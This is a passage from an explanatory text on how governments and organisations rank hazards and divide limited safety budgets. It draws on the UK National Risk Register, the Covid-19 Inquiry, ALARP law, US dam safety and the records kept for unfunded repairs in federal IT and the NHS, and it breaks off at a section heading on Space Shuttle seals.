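Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) added environmental harm in *Ecological Risk Ranking*. In three sessions, 23 members of the public ranked ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, using summary sheets with 20 attributes. The two kinds of ranking were again reasonably consistent, for both individuals and groups. Discussion brought people's rankings closer together. Participants were satisfied with the result and supported using the method to advise real decisions.

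This is encouraging, but it comes from 23 people ranking risks in an invented county, where nobody would lose a job or a subsidy over the ranking. Participants may also have agreed after discussion partly because they wanted to. The consistency between the two procedures is more useful, because it suggests that ordinary people given good summaries can rank very different harms in line with their own stated values. A ranking made this way also leaves a record of the weights that critics can challenge, which is more explicit than anything the EPA's work groups left.

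### The UK National Risk Register

The British government has to compare a wider range of dangers than the EPA did, and its method looks more like the grids in the previous section. Since 2008 it has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July. It has 95 entries, up from 89 in 2025, according to the Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026).

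A government department owns each risk and describes a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for it, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Panels of outside experts then challenge the department's work.

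The likelihood score is the chance of that scenario, so the ordinary floods of a British winter don't count towards it. The five bands are:

| Score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but the chance of attacks over two, because threats from people change faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied an earlier edition, explains that officials judge the chance of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

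Scoring attacks over two years and accidents over five can give equally likely events different ranks. Suppose an attack and an accident each have a 2% chance of happening in any year. Over two years the chance of the attack is about 4%, which scores 3. Over five years the chance of the accident is nearly 10%, which scores 4, so the accident sits a row higher on the chart. There is a good reason not to forecast terrorism five years ahead, but the likelihoods need converting to a common period before anyone compares the rows.

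Impact also runs from 1 to 5. Officials consider seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the score, much as one qualifying result is enough in the American military's table. This moves the problem of the estuary and the 45 lives into the scales, because whoever decides what counts as a 4 for the economy and a 4 for human welfare has already weighed one against the other. Scoring by the most severe consequences also means that a disaster that is terrible in one respect can score as high as one that is terrible in most.

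The chart plots likelihood against impact. A pandemic and a failure of the water supply share the worst occupied cell, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. A national power cut is also catastrophic but less likely. Water supply failure reached the top impact score only in this edition, after further analysis found much worse effects on essential services, so a risk can move up the chart because it has been studied more closely. The numbers printed in the cells are labels for looking up each entry, not ranks. With 95 entries in 25 cells, many risks tie. The chart also has the usual flaws of scoring grids. For example, a pandemic in which half the population falls ill has the same impact score as a loss of drinking water because 5 is the highest score.

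AI has no cell of its own. The government treats it as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it by a separate method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks. Departments must explain how the chronic risks worsen the sudden ones, so AI appears in the register mainly through entries such as cyber attacks, which it makes faster and easier to launch. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in this year's edition, including interference in the democratic process. None concerns loss of control over AI.

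A member of parliament had asked for that in February. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied by pointing to AI's status as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The chronic label fits AI's effects on jobs or trust, which build up over years, but it fits a sudden loss of control poorly. Because that scenario is kept off the chart, nobody can use the chart to compare it with a pandemic.

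### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19, yet the country was still badly prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, partly attributes this to the scenarios that officials used.

Before 2020 the assessments had two scenarios for infectious disease in humans, one for influenza and one for any other new disease. The assumed deaths were very far apart:

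| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The second column came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The government's scientific advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger outbreak, but the Department of Health based the scenario on SARS alone. A new coronavirus that could kill hundreds of thousands therefore had no entry. The inquiry concluded that such a pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, and called the omission a "fundamental error".

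The two columns also rested on different assumptions. Officials estimated the impact of influenza without countermeasures, but for other diseases they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. In the terms of the first section, they were comparing an initial risk with a residual one. The influenza entry also made mass illness look inevitable, so plans dealt with coping with the sick and the dead and said little about stopping the spread. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017, pressed for more attention to prevention so often that he told the inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

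A briefing for Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in 2018 gave two figures that a minister could easily misread as a single forecast. Officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The 3% covers pandemics of any severity, including those of 1957 and 1968, which were far milder than that of 1918, while the death toll is for an extreme one.

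The inquiry also criticised officials for neglecting knock-on effects. They had not assessed the risks of the response itself, and lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. They had also paid too little attention to people made vulnerable by poverty or poor health, and given too much weight to likelihood. The inquiry agreed on likelihood with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021 and wanted decisions to be based mainly on impact and preparedness.

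Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. I think her objection has force against the inquiry's full list of recommendations, which would multiply the work on every entry, but much less against adding one scenario for a severe pandemic that wasn't influenza. If likelihood were dropped, a list ordered by impact alone would have no obvious way to keep out remote catastrophes. Assessors would have to exclude them by testing whether each worst-case scenario was plausible, which is itself a judgement about likelihood.

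In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) accepted that risk assessment should not rest on a single scenario, and said its guidance already required departments to produce several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general response capabilities. It also promised to trial an approach based on preparedness instead of likelihood by 2026. By the following summer the UK Government (2025) had started work on the trial with the Royal Academy and recruited expert panels to challenge departments' assumptions.

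Progress since then has been slow. The UK Government (2026) reported in July that it was still reviewing the method and that changes would follow from 2027. The 2026 register still gives each risk a reasonable worst case. Its pandemic entry now covers an unknown pathogen, which corrects the worst omission. The assumption that up to half the population falls ill is the same as in 2014.

### What the ranking decides about money

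Placing a risk on the chart does not provide money to reduce it. The chart also doesn't show what it would cost to reduce a risk, or how much a given sum would reduce it, so the Treasury cannot tell from it whether the next £100 million should go to reservoirs or vaccines. A pandemic was at the top of the list for fifteen years, but Britain still did not have a system for testing and tracing people on a large scale. In Northern Ireland, the health department's own register for 2018/19 listed the risk that the health service might be unable to respond to an emergency, but the inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about it. England's education department had a similar problem with crumbling school buildings.

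The autumn 2024 budget included £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection. Ministers had the memory of Covid-19 to support that decision. Before the pandemic, a high score on a risk grid had not been enough to secure such funding.

The register influences spending indirectly. Many emergencies have the same consequences, such as lost power or crowded hospitals, so the government maintains stockpiles and response teams that can be used in several of them. It uses the worst-case scenarios to develop a set of planning assumptions, and a separate National Capabilities Assessment compares 23 response capabilities with those assumptions. The gaps it finds are much closer to a list of unfunded mitigations than anything on the public chart, but the assessment is internal.

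Other public bodies are free to rank risks differently. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, keep their own registers. Norfolk gives priority to coastal surges, and Cheshire to its industrial sites. In March 2026 the board of NHS England asked why its preparedness work covered both pandemics and cyber attacks when only cyber attacks appeared on its strategic risk register. The answer was that preparedness work follows the national register, which covers the whole country, while NHS England's registers concentrate on the organisation itself. A pandemic can therefore be one of the two worst risks facing the country without appearing on the main list that NHS England's board reviews.

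## How a limited budget is divided among hazards

The rankings so far order hazards by how bad they are, but the budget is spent on fixes. The worst hazard may have an expensive fix that works poorly, while a moderate one has a cheap fix that works well. The head teacher who mended a fence before a more dangerous corridor roof faced this problem on a small scale.

### Spending £4 million on the invented site

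Suppose the managers of the invented site have £4 million to spend this year. Their engineers have found one fix for each of the five hazards, and the managers can't buy part of a fix.

| Hazard | Expected yearly loss (£m) | Cost of fix (£m) | Share of risk removed | Yearly loss removed (£m) | Removed per £1m spent (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fire | 1.0 | 4 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| B. Flood | 0.6 | 1.5 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
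| C. Roof failure | 0.4 | 1 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| D. Power loss | 0.25 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| E. Chemical release | 0.5 | 6 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.075 |

Fire has the highest expected loss, but dealing with it uses the whole £4 million budget and removes £0.6 million of expected loss a year. The fixes for the flood, the roof and the power supply cost £3 million together and remove £1.04 million a year. Managers who fund the hazard with the highest expected loss first therefore spend a third more and prevent little more than half as much loss.

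Each fix has a cost *c* and a benefit *b*, which here is the yearly loss it removes. The variable *x* is 1 if the managers buy the fix and 0 if they don't. They want the values of *x* that make the total of *b* × *x* as large as possible while the total of *c* × *x* stays within the budget. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. Five fixes give only 32 possible sets, which can be checked by hand, and no set costing £4 million or less removes more yearly loss than flood, roof and power. Forty fixes give about a trillion sets, but ordinary software can usually handle a problem of that size.

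Many organisations work down the last column of the table, buying the best value per pound until the money runs out. This shortcut gives the right answer here, but it can fail because a fix can't be bought in part. With a budget of £5.5 million, an organisation using it would still buy power, roof and flood, leaving £2.5 million unspent because both remaining fixes cost more than that. Fire, roof and power cost exactly £5.5 million and remove £1.16 million a year, more than the shortcut's selection. The flood defence is therefore worth buying with £4 million but not with £5.5 million.

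After the managers spend £3 million, £1.71 million of expected yearly loss remains, and the fire and the chemical release account for £1.5 million of it. One is the largest hazard on the site and the other is the most severe. Fixing both would cost £10 million and the managers have £1 million left, so they are £9 million short and refer both fixes to the board. They should send the whole table with the request, because otherwise the board may wonder why the site spent its own money on protecting against power cuts while its two worst hazards went untouched.

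### Fixes that serve several hazards

The table pairs each fix with one hazard, but a real fix often reduces several. Suppose the site could replace its old storage building for £4 million, and the new one would remove half of the fire risk, 80% of the flood risk and 90% of the roof risk. A manager who considers one hazard at a time will reject the new building, because each of the three hazards has its own fix that costs no more and removes at least as much of that risk. But across all three hazards, the new building would remove £1.34 million of risk a year, more than the best set of fixes in the table.

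Fixes can also overlap. If a flood wall and a set of pumps would each prevent 80% of flood damage, and they fail independently, the two together prevent 96%, so whichever the site buys second adds only 16 percentage points. Some fixes also move risk from one group to another. HSE gives the example of scaffold fans, the sloping boards that stop falling objects from hitting passers-by. If the danger to the scaffolders who fit them, once properly controlled, still exceeds the danger to the public, the fans should not be used.

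Two common pieces of advice are to choose the set of activities with the greatest benefit, and to give every activity a priority and work down the list until the money runs out. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) found that the two are inconsistent when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, as they often are in practice. For example, two fixes might rely on the same make of sensor, so that a fault in the sensor would disable both. A cautious organisation might prefer to buy one of them with an unrelated fix of slightly lower value. Separate scores for each fix can't reflect that preference, because the worth of a fix depends on what else the organisation buys.

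The usual reply is to value whole sets of fixes. The site's engineers could add the storage building to the table as a sixth option and rule out any set that includes both the building and the fixes it replaces. This works only once somebody has thought of the building, which a risk register with one row and one owner per hazard doesn't encourage.

### How wrong the probabilities can be

Most figures in the table are estimates. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for less likely events with worse consequences, so the managers probably know least about the most severe hazard.

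They can still check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. The fire fix would be a better choice than the other three combined only if it removed more than £1.04 million of expected loss a year, which would require the annual probability of a fire to be about 0.035 instead of 0.02. That margin is small, because it is hard to tell the two probabilities apart from a record of one fire in fifty years.

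The chemical release's ranking is far more sensitive to its estimated probability. At the low end of the engineers' range, 0.0001 a year, the £6 million fix removes £0.015 million of expected loss a year for each million spent, the worst value on the site by far. At the high end, 0.003, it removes £0.45 million, the best value on the site. A study to narrow the range would be a sensible use of some of the leftover £1 million.

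Assessing every hazard would not be sensible, because assessments and repairs are paid for from the same budget. In slides on risk ranking, Fischhoff (2013) warns that systematic priority setting can spread resources thin, and suggests that its efficiency may depend on, among other things, the cost of learning about each risk and how much precision the decision requires.

Varying the figures doesn't help with a hazard that is missing from the model. Miller, in a paper for a chemical engineering safety conference, describes an explosion in a water treatment building. Flammable gas had built up inside, and a heater element ignited it because the electrical equipment did not meet the explosion-proof standard. The plant's quantitative risk models had directed attention to the systems with the most densely concentrated equipment and omitted this danger because it did not fit their structure. Miller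 counts the models among the root causes and thinks any competent safety engineer would have seen the problem on a walk around the plant. One accident can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to keep some money for inspections and for defects that nobody has quantified.

### Catastrophes and limits

Minimising expected loss may be the wrong goal even if the probabilities are exactly right, because a £1 billion release might bankrupt the site's owner. HSE similarly believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, and that judgements about safety spending should reflect this.

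Engineers compare accidents of different sizes on a *frequency-number curve*, or F–N curve. It plots F, the total yearly frequency of accidents that would kill N or more people, against N. Both axes are normally logarithmic. Suppose that one fire in ten at the invented site kills one worker, a chemical release would kill 100 people nearby, and the other hazards kill nobody. F is then 0.0025 a year for N = 1 (0.002 from fires and 0.0005 from releases), 0.0005 for N from 2 to 100, and zero above 100.

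A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart. Under a British benchmark from 2001, an accident that would kill 50 or more people is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is once in 100 years for one or more deaths and once in 10,000 years for 100 or more. The site meets the limit for one or more deaths, but the chemical release, expected once in 2,000 years, is at five times the limit for 100 or more.

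The slope of the line determines how much extra weight large accidents get. On the line just described, an accident of any size may contribute at most 0.01 expected deaths a year, so the limit is no stricter for one large accident than for many small ones. The Dutch have used a steeper line for industrial sites, on which a tenfold rise in deaths lowers the permitted frequency a hundredfold. Even the gentler line constrains the site's managers, because they can't leave a breach in place and spend the money on cheap ways to reduce losses from power cuts.

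When a risk limit applies, the managers must first fund the measures that bring every hazard within it, then spend what is left on the best value. The chemical fix, which came last when ranked by value for money, would reduce releases to about one in 20,000 years. That is within the limit, but the fix costs £6 million and they have £4 million. They need more money, a smaller stock of the chemical, or a site that does not store it.

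Other limits protect individuals. Britain's framework came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's 1987 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, according to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the government by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton. The framework has three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Risks in the middle are tolerable if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom, "broadly acceptable" region are comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life, and regulators rarely press for further reductions. For a member of the public, the upper limit of this region is a one in a million chance of death per year.

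Limits of this kind are also the main answer to the complaint that maximising benefit is unfair. Suppose 20 villagers beside a chemical store each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed every year, while 100,000 people in a town each face a 1 in a million chance from another hazard. The expected deaths are 0.02 a year in the village and 0.1 in the town. If the budget can remove only one of these risks, minimising expected deaths means protecting the town, although each villager's risk is a thousand times higher. Under the tolerability framework, the village is protected instead, which leaves 0.08 more expected deaths a year than protecting the town would.

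Nobody can show by arithmetic that protecting the villagers is worth the additional deaths in the town. The argument for protecting them is that they may get little from the store, and few people would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk so that strangers could avoid a tiny one. Against this, the deaths in the town matter just as much, even though nobody will ever know which of those people the money would have saved. HSE leans towards the exposed individual by asking firms to assess the danger to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a major hazard.

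### What is reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is within the limits, a British employer must keep spending to reduce it, up to a point that the courts first set in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim for compensation over an unsafe mine roadway. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

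Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to prove a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A measure is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable to employers generally. Safety professionals call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". No court has set how many times greater than the benefit a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, cites figures that John Locke, a former head of the Health and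 Safety Executive (HSE), suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. They allow the cost to reach up to three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is higher.

Suppose the site's engineers propose rebuilding its main hall in fireproof materials for £30 million, which would remove £0.3 million a year of fire risk beyond what the £4 million fix removes. Over 20 years the benefit is £6 million, so the cost is five times the benefit. This ignores discounting and assumes that the losses are mainly deaths and injuries, which is the harm the Act covers. The owner could refuse if the people in danger were workers. If they were members of the public facing a high risk, the owner would have to rebuild, because the cost would need to be more than ten times the benefit to justify refusing.

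Over the same 20 years, the original £4 million fire fix prevents £12 million of loss, and the original £6 million chemical fix prevents £9 million. Neither fix costs more than the loss it prevents, let alone grossly more, so British law would probably require both, even though the managers could not afford them.

HSE does not consider whether a firm can afford a measure, on the grounds that it must give all firms a level playing field. ONR takes the same view, but accepts that priorities and the means to do the work can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble". The managers might therefore defend leaving the fire fix until next year and doing the flood, roof and power fixes first, but they would struggle to defend never doing it.

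The remaining life of a site also matters. If the site were to close in five years, the £4 million fire fix would prevent only £3 million of loss. ONR may accept this kind of argument where the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. Without that condition, an owner could avoid repairs for decades by repeatedly postponing closure.

Most firms never do cost-benefit calculations. They follow *relevant good practice*, meaning published standards and established methods that regulators accept as sufficient for a familiar hazard. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a cost-benefit calculation as a supplement to engineering arguments, and won't accept one as a reason to tolerate an intolerable risk.

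Critics say the requirements under this duty only ever get stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce points to the radiation dose below which ONR stops pressing for improvements for people living near a nuclear site, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The figure comes from dividing the one in a million yearly risk of death by an assumed 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times as much, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The Taskforce also describes a developer that added expensive air filters to a reactor design, reducing emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

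That filter is a good example of waste but a weaker argument against the gross disproportion test, because a cost so far out of line with its benefit would presumably fail even that test. The Taskforce reports that operators often add controls because they expect this to be easier than arguing with the regulator, and a new legal test would not change that by itself. The Taskforce also wants operators to use cost-benefit analysis more, which would at least give them evidence to use in those arguments.

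The legal basis of the gross disproportion test is less secure than its long use suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, a safety magazine article, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act. In the more recent *Quantum v Baker*, discussed in Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The Taskforce proposed replacing the test with one of proportionality, which would also consider whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity.

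The government chose a narrower change. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of the year, and to set up a panel of experts to clarify what counts as tolerable. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, which found that by the end of September the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late and only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress. ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. Its July consultation draft (ONR, 2026) renames "Basic Safety Objectives", such as the 0.02 millisievert figure, as "Regulatory Focus Levels", which is harder to mistake for a target.

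The United States may go further. In July 2026 its nuclear regulator proposed to drop the related rule that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep its maximum doses, the Los Angeles Times reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026). The regulator expects doses to stay far below the maximum anyway, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. That seems plausible for existing plants, but a maximum alone gives an operator no legal reason to buy a cheap fix for a risk already under it, and cheap fixes were the best value on the invented site.

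### The Army Corps of Engineers' dams

The duty in Britain falls on each operator separately, and the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that nobody is responsible for the total risk. For instance, a delay to safety work in a dockyard may make submarines less safe at sea, but no single organisation has to weigh the two. The US Army Corps of Engineers is better placed to do this for dams because it is responsible for more than 700 of them, along with 1,600 levee systems, according to *How Flood Mapping Tools Help USACE Decide to Invest*, an article from DVIDS, the American military's media service.

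In 2005 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers began a quick screening of all its dams, then about 694, using information it already had. The Corps' *Program Activities* describes the result as a "clear but basic understanding" of where the greatest risks were. The Corps then assigned each dam to one of five Dam Safety Action Classes. Classes I and II are for the highest-risk dams, which need "urgent and compelling action", and Class V is for dams that need only routine safety work. The Corps judged that more than 300 dams, over two-fifths of the total, posed moderate to extremely high risks, and drew up an investment plan for them.

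The classes rank hazards, so the plan still has to rank the repairs. Two Class I dams may need very different repairs, such as a new drainage system at one and years of foundation work at the other. The Corps' Risk Management Center, created after Hurricane Katrina, puts the risk to life first when it advises where to reinvest. In its own account on DVIDS, the Corps credits the centre with saving taxpayers billions of dollars over 15 years by directing money to the most critical structures, but the account gives no comparison with what the Corps would otherwise have spent.

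Dams also compete with harbours, rivers and wetlands for the same construction money. In testimony to Congress on the 2027 budget, Graham (2026) said the aim was to produce "as much value as possible" from the available funds. The Corps chooses projects mainly for their economic, environmental and safety returns. When selecting projects, it gives priority, according to risk, to certain work at dams it owns and operates, including stopping water from seeping through or under them and strengthening those that could become unstable under ordinary loads. This resembles what the invented site needed, which was to set aside some money for catastrophic hazards before comparing returns.

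Large repairs are hard to fund from yearly budgets. The project at Bluestone Dam in West Virginia is now in its fifth and final stage. In the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to examine WRDA 2026 and USACE projects, programs, priorities* (2026), a senator said the project will protect more than 150,000 people and $20 billion of infrastructure. Splitting the work into stages lets the Corps start before it has all the money. But the early stages may give people downstream little protection, so each stage could show a low benefit per dollar when judged alone.

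The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) cites a backlog of at least $100 billion for all of the Corps' water projects, of which dam safety is only a part. Congress has authorised many projects that it has not yet funded, and ASCE warns that the delays can increase costs. A delayed repair can therefore fall down the list even though the dam is no safer, because each dollar spent on it removes less risk as its cost rises.

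## How an inadequate defence is written down

Most unfunded repairs exist mainly as entries in a register, unlike the work at Bluestone Dam, which is hard to forget while builders are on site. Once the managers who made the decision have moved on, the entry may be their successors' only record that a warning cone is being used in place of a roof repair.

### What each field is for

The school's entry for its corridor roof might look like this.

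| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Roofing above the main corridor has split along a seam | An inspector can check whether the defect is still there |
| Risk | A child slips on the wet floor and breaks a bone | Managers can compare the defect with others |
| Compensating measure | Caretaker mops and puts out a cone before each wet break | Somebody can check that it is happening |
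| Owner | Head teacher for the repair, caretaker for the cone | The council knows whom to ask |
| Proper fix | Replace the roofing | Nobody mistakes the cone for the solution |
| Cost and obstacle | £40,000, no money this year | The entry can support a funding request |
| Due date | None; review on 1 February | The question comes back |

People often merge the weakness and the risk. An entry that reads only "slippery corridor" may lead someone to buy a better mop, and after a year or two nobody remembers that the cause is a split roof. Recording the fix separately from the compensating measure prevents a similar mistake, because a manager who sees only "cone in place" may reasonably think the problem is solved.

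The compensating measure needs its own owner because it can fail independently. If the caretaker goes on leave in a wet November, the risk returns to its original level, but the register still shows the lower one. While the due date is blank for lack of money, the review date matters more, because the head can meet it without spending anything.

### Federal plans of action and milestones

US federal agencies keep such a record, called a *plan of action and milestones*, for weaknesses in their computer systems. The White House budget office set out the original format in an October 2001 memorandum, *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones*. That format has columns for the weakness, the office responsible, the resources required, the scheduled completion date, the milestones, changes to the milestones, the review that found the weakness, and the current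 status.

Two of the instructions are unusually good because they separate a request for funds from a request for something else, which many registers don't do. Under resources, an agency must give the estimated cost and say whether it expects to move existing money or ask for more. It must also name obstacles other than money, such as a lack of staff or the need to replace an old system.

The other instruction is that nobody may change the original completion date. If the work slips, the new date goes in the column for changed milestones. Suppose an agency promised to encrypt a database by March 2025, then by September 2025, then by June 2026. A register that held only the current date would show the work as on time until June 2026, while the federal format would show that the deadline had slipped by fifteen months.

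Keeping the dates on record doesn't ensure that anyone meets them. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on millions of government employees, repeatedly found that OPM's plan items were more than 120 days overdue. The agency's auditors had been reporting serious weaknesses in its security programme since 2007. In 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. They had got in with a contractor's stolen login details, and the auditors had criticised the agency for not requiring a second proof of identity. OPM had a record of its weaknesses, though the theft doesn't show that overdue paperwork causes breaches.

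Some records need much less detail. The Department of Defense's *DoD Vulnerability Management* (2020), an instruction for the American armed forces, lists six items for a report on a security flaw, including the flaw's name, the date of discovery, a severity score and a recommended correction. A report must contain "one or more" of them, so the name alone would comply. The list does not include an owner, a cost or a due date. The instruction does require units to track mitigations and accepted risks, and to compare successive scans to confirm that a flaw is gone.

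### Overdue and accepted flaws in cloud services

Federal agencies also rent computing from private cloud companies, whose security flaws the agencies cannot fix. FedRAMP, the government programme that certifies these services, rewrote its rules in June 2026, and the new rules on flaws become mandatory on 7 December 2026. According to FedRAMP (2026), companies that don't follow them can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, and will lose it after that.

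Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a company must rate each flaw from N1 to N5 by the harm agencies would suffer if it were exploited. It also judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw from the internet and would be likely to succeed. The document sets time limits for lowering the rating. For example, a flaw that could cripple one agency's use of a service is an N4. If the service is in the second-highest certification class and attackers can reach and probably exploit the flaw, the company should lower the rating within four days of evaluating it. If a partial measure reduces it to N3, the limit becomes 16 days, and at N2 it becomes 48.

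This works better than a single deadline for the final repair because it gives the company a reason to put in a compensating measure quickly. The company then gets extra time but must still make the repair. FedRAMP also separates *mitigation*, which reduces the risk from a flaw, from *remediation*, which eliminates the flaw. A "fully mitigated" flaw poses negligible risk but still exists.

An *overdue* flaw is one that the company intends to fix but has not fixed, or will not fix, in time. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) defines an *accepted* flaw as one that the company does not intend to fully mitigate or remediate, or one that has stayed open too long. The company must label a flaw accepted after 192 days, even if it still plans to fix it.

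The forced label stops a company from describing a flaw as "in progress" for three years. NASA similarly treats a decision to proceed as formal acceptance of a project's accumulated risk. For an ordinary flaw, the company must estimate when the flaw's rating will next be reduced and what the new rating will be. Once the flaw is labelled as accepted, the company must explain why it is accepted but no longer has to give those estimates. A company that plans to finish a repair on day 200 can therefore stop giving a date on day 192, when the agencies using the service would most like to have one. Neither kind of entry requires an owner or a cost.

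Agencies may rarely review an accepted flaw, because FedRAMP recommends that they generally do so only when a company adds it to the list, or when they update their own risk assessment after a change in how they use the service. Companies must still list accepted flaws in a quarterly report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains, so the flaws stay visible. Agencies are also supposed to include these flaws in their own plans of action and milestones where relevant, and a conscientious agency could add the missing owner and date there.

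### The health service's repair backlog

England's National Health Service (NHS) records its unfunded repairs as sums of money. Each year, every hospital trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals, must estimate the cost of restoring its buildings to a defined condition. NHS England's *Summary page and dataset for ERIC 2023/24* describes this *backlog maintenance* as work that should already have been done, and excludes planned maintenance.

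English NHS trusts sort the cost of their maintenance backlog into four classes: low, moderate, significant and high risk. Nuffield Trust's *Cost of maintenance backlog in the English NHS* quotes the official definition of high risk, which covers repairs that a trust must make urgently to prevent "catastrophic failure, major disruption to clinical services" or safety defects that could cause serious injury or prosecution.

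The total rose from £13.8 billion in 2023/24 to £15.9 billion in 2024/25. NHS Alliance (2026), which represents health service organisations, puts it at £17.3 billion in 2025/26. It also reports that the high and significant classes make up well over half of the latest figure, and that incidents in which building failures disrupted clinical services rose by more than 60% in a year.

The classes are more useful than the total. HEFMA's *Critical risk backlog soars in latest ERIC data*, from the association of hospital facilities managers, puts the high-risk class at £3.5 billion in 2024/25, up 27.8% in a year, and the significant class at £5.6 billion, up 14.2%. The other two classes totalled about £6.8 billion and grew by roughly 11%. The high-risk class therefore grew fastest. One would expect the opposite if trusts were repairing the worst defects first and letting the rest wait, but defects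 get worse while they wait, so a trust can spend its whole budget on high-risk repairs and still see that class grow as neglected boilers move up into it.

Trusts produce these figures by assessing their own buildings, and according to the government's data site, the data are as the reporting organisations provided them. Building-cost inflation or a more thorough survey can raise the total without any roof getting worse. However, the National Audit Office's *Government building maintenance backlog is at least £49 billion, spending watchdog says* found that the NHS backlog still grew by an average of £800 million a year between 2013/14 and 2022/23 after adjusting for inflation.

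Some repairs have no cost estimate, so the dangers they would fix are missing from any total measured in pounds. In November 2026, Patient Safety Learning's *Ministers accused of ‘gambling with safety’* reported that ministers did not know what it would cost to repair England's run-down maternity units, although health service leaders had said a year earlier that poor infrastructure left 43% of maternity and neonatal units short of basic safety standards.

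The three civilian records leave out different things.

| Field | Federal plan (2001 format) | FedRAMP accepted flaw | NHS national return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Responsible office | No field | The trust |
| Cost of fix | Estimate, with source of funds | No field | Total for each risk class |
| Due date | Original date, never changed | No field | No field |
| Compensating measure | No separate field | Optional | No field |

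What the record contains depends largely on who will read it. The Treasury can use a total in pounds to decide how much capital to provide, and an agency can use a severity rating to decide whether to keep renting a service. Neither the total nor the rating shows whether the temporary defence is still working, so the hospital or the cloud company has to keep that information in its own register.

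### The Space Shuttle's booster seals

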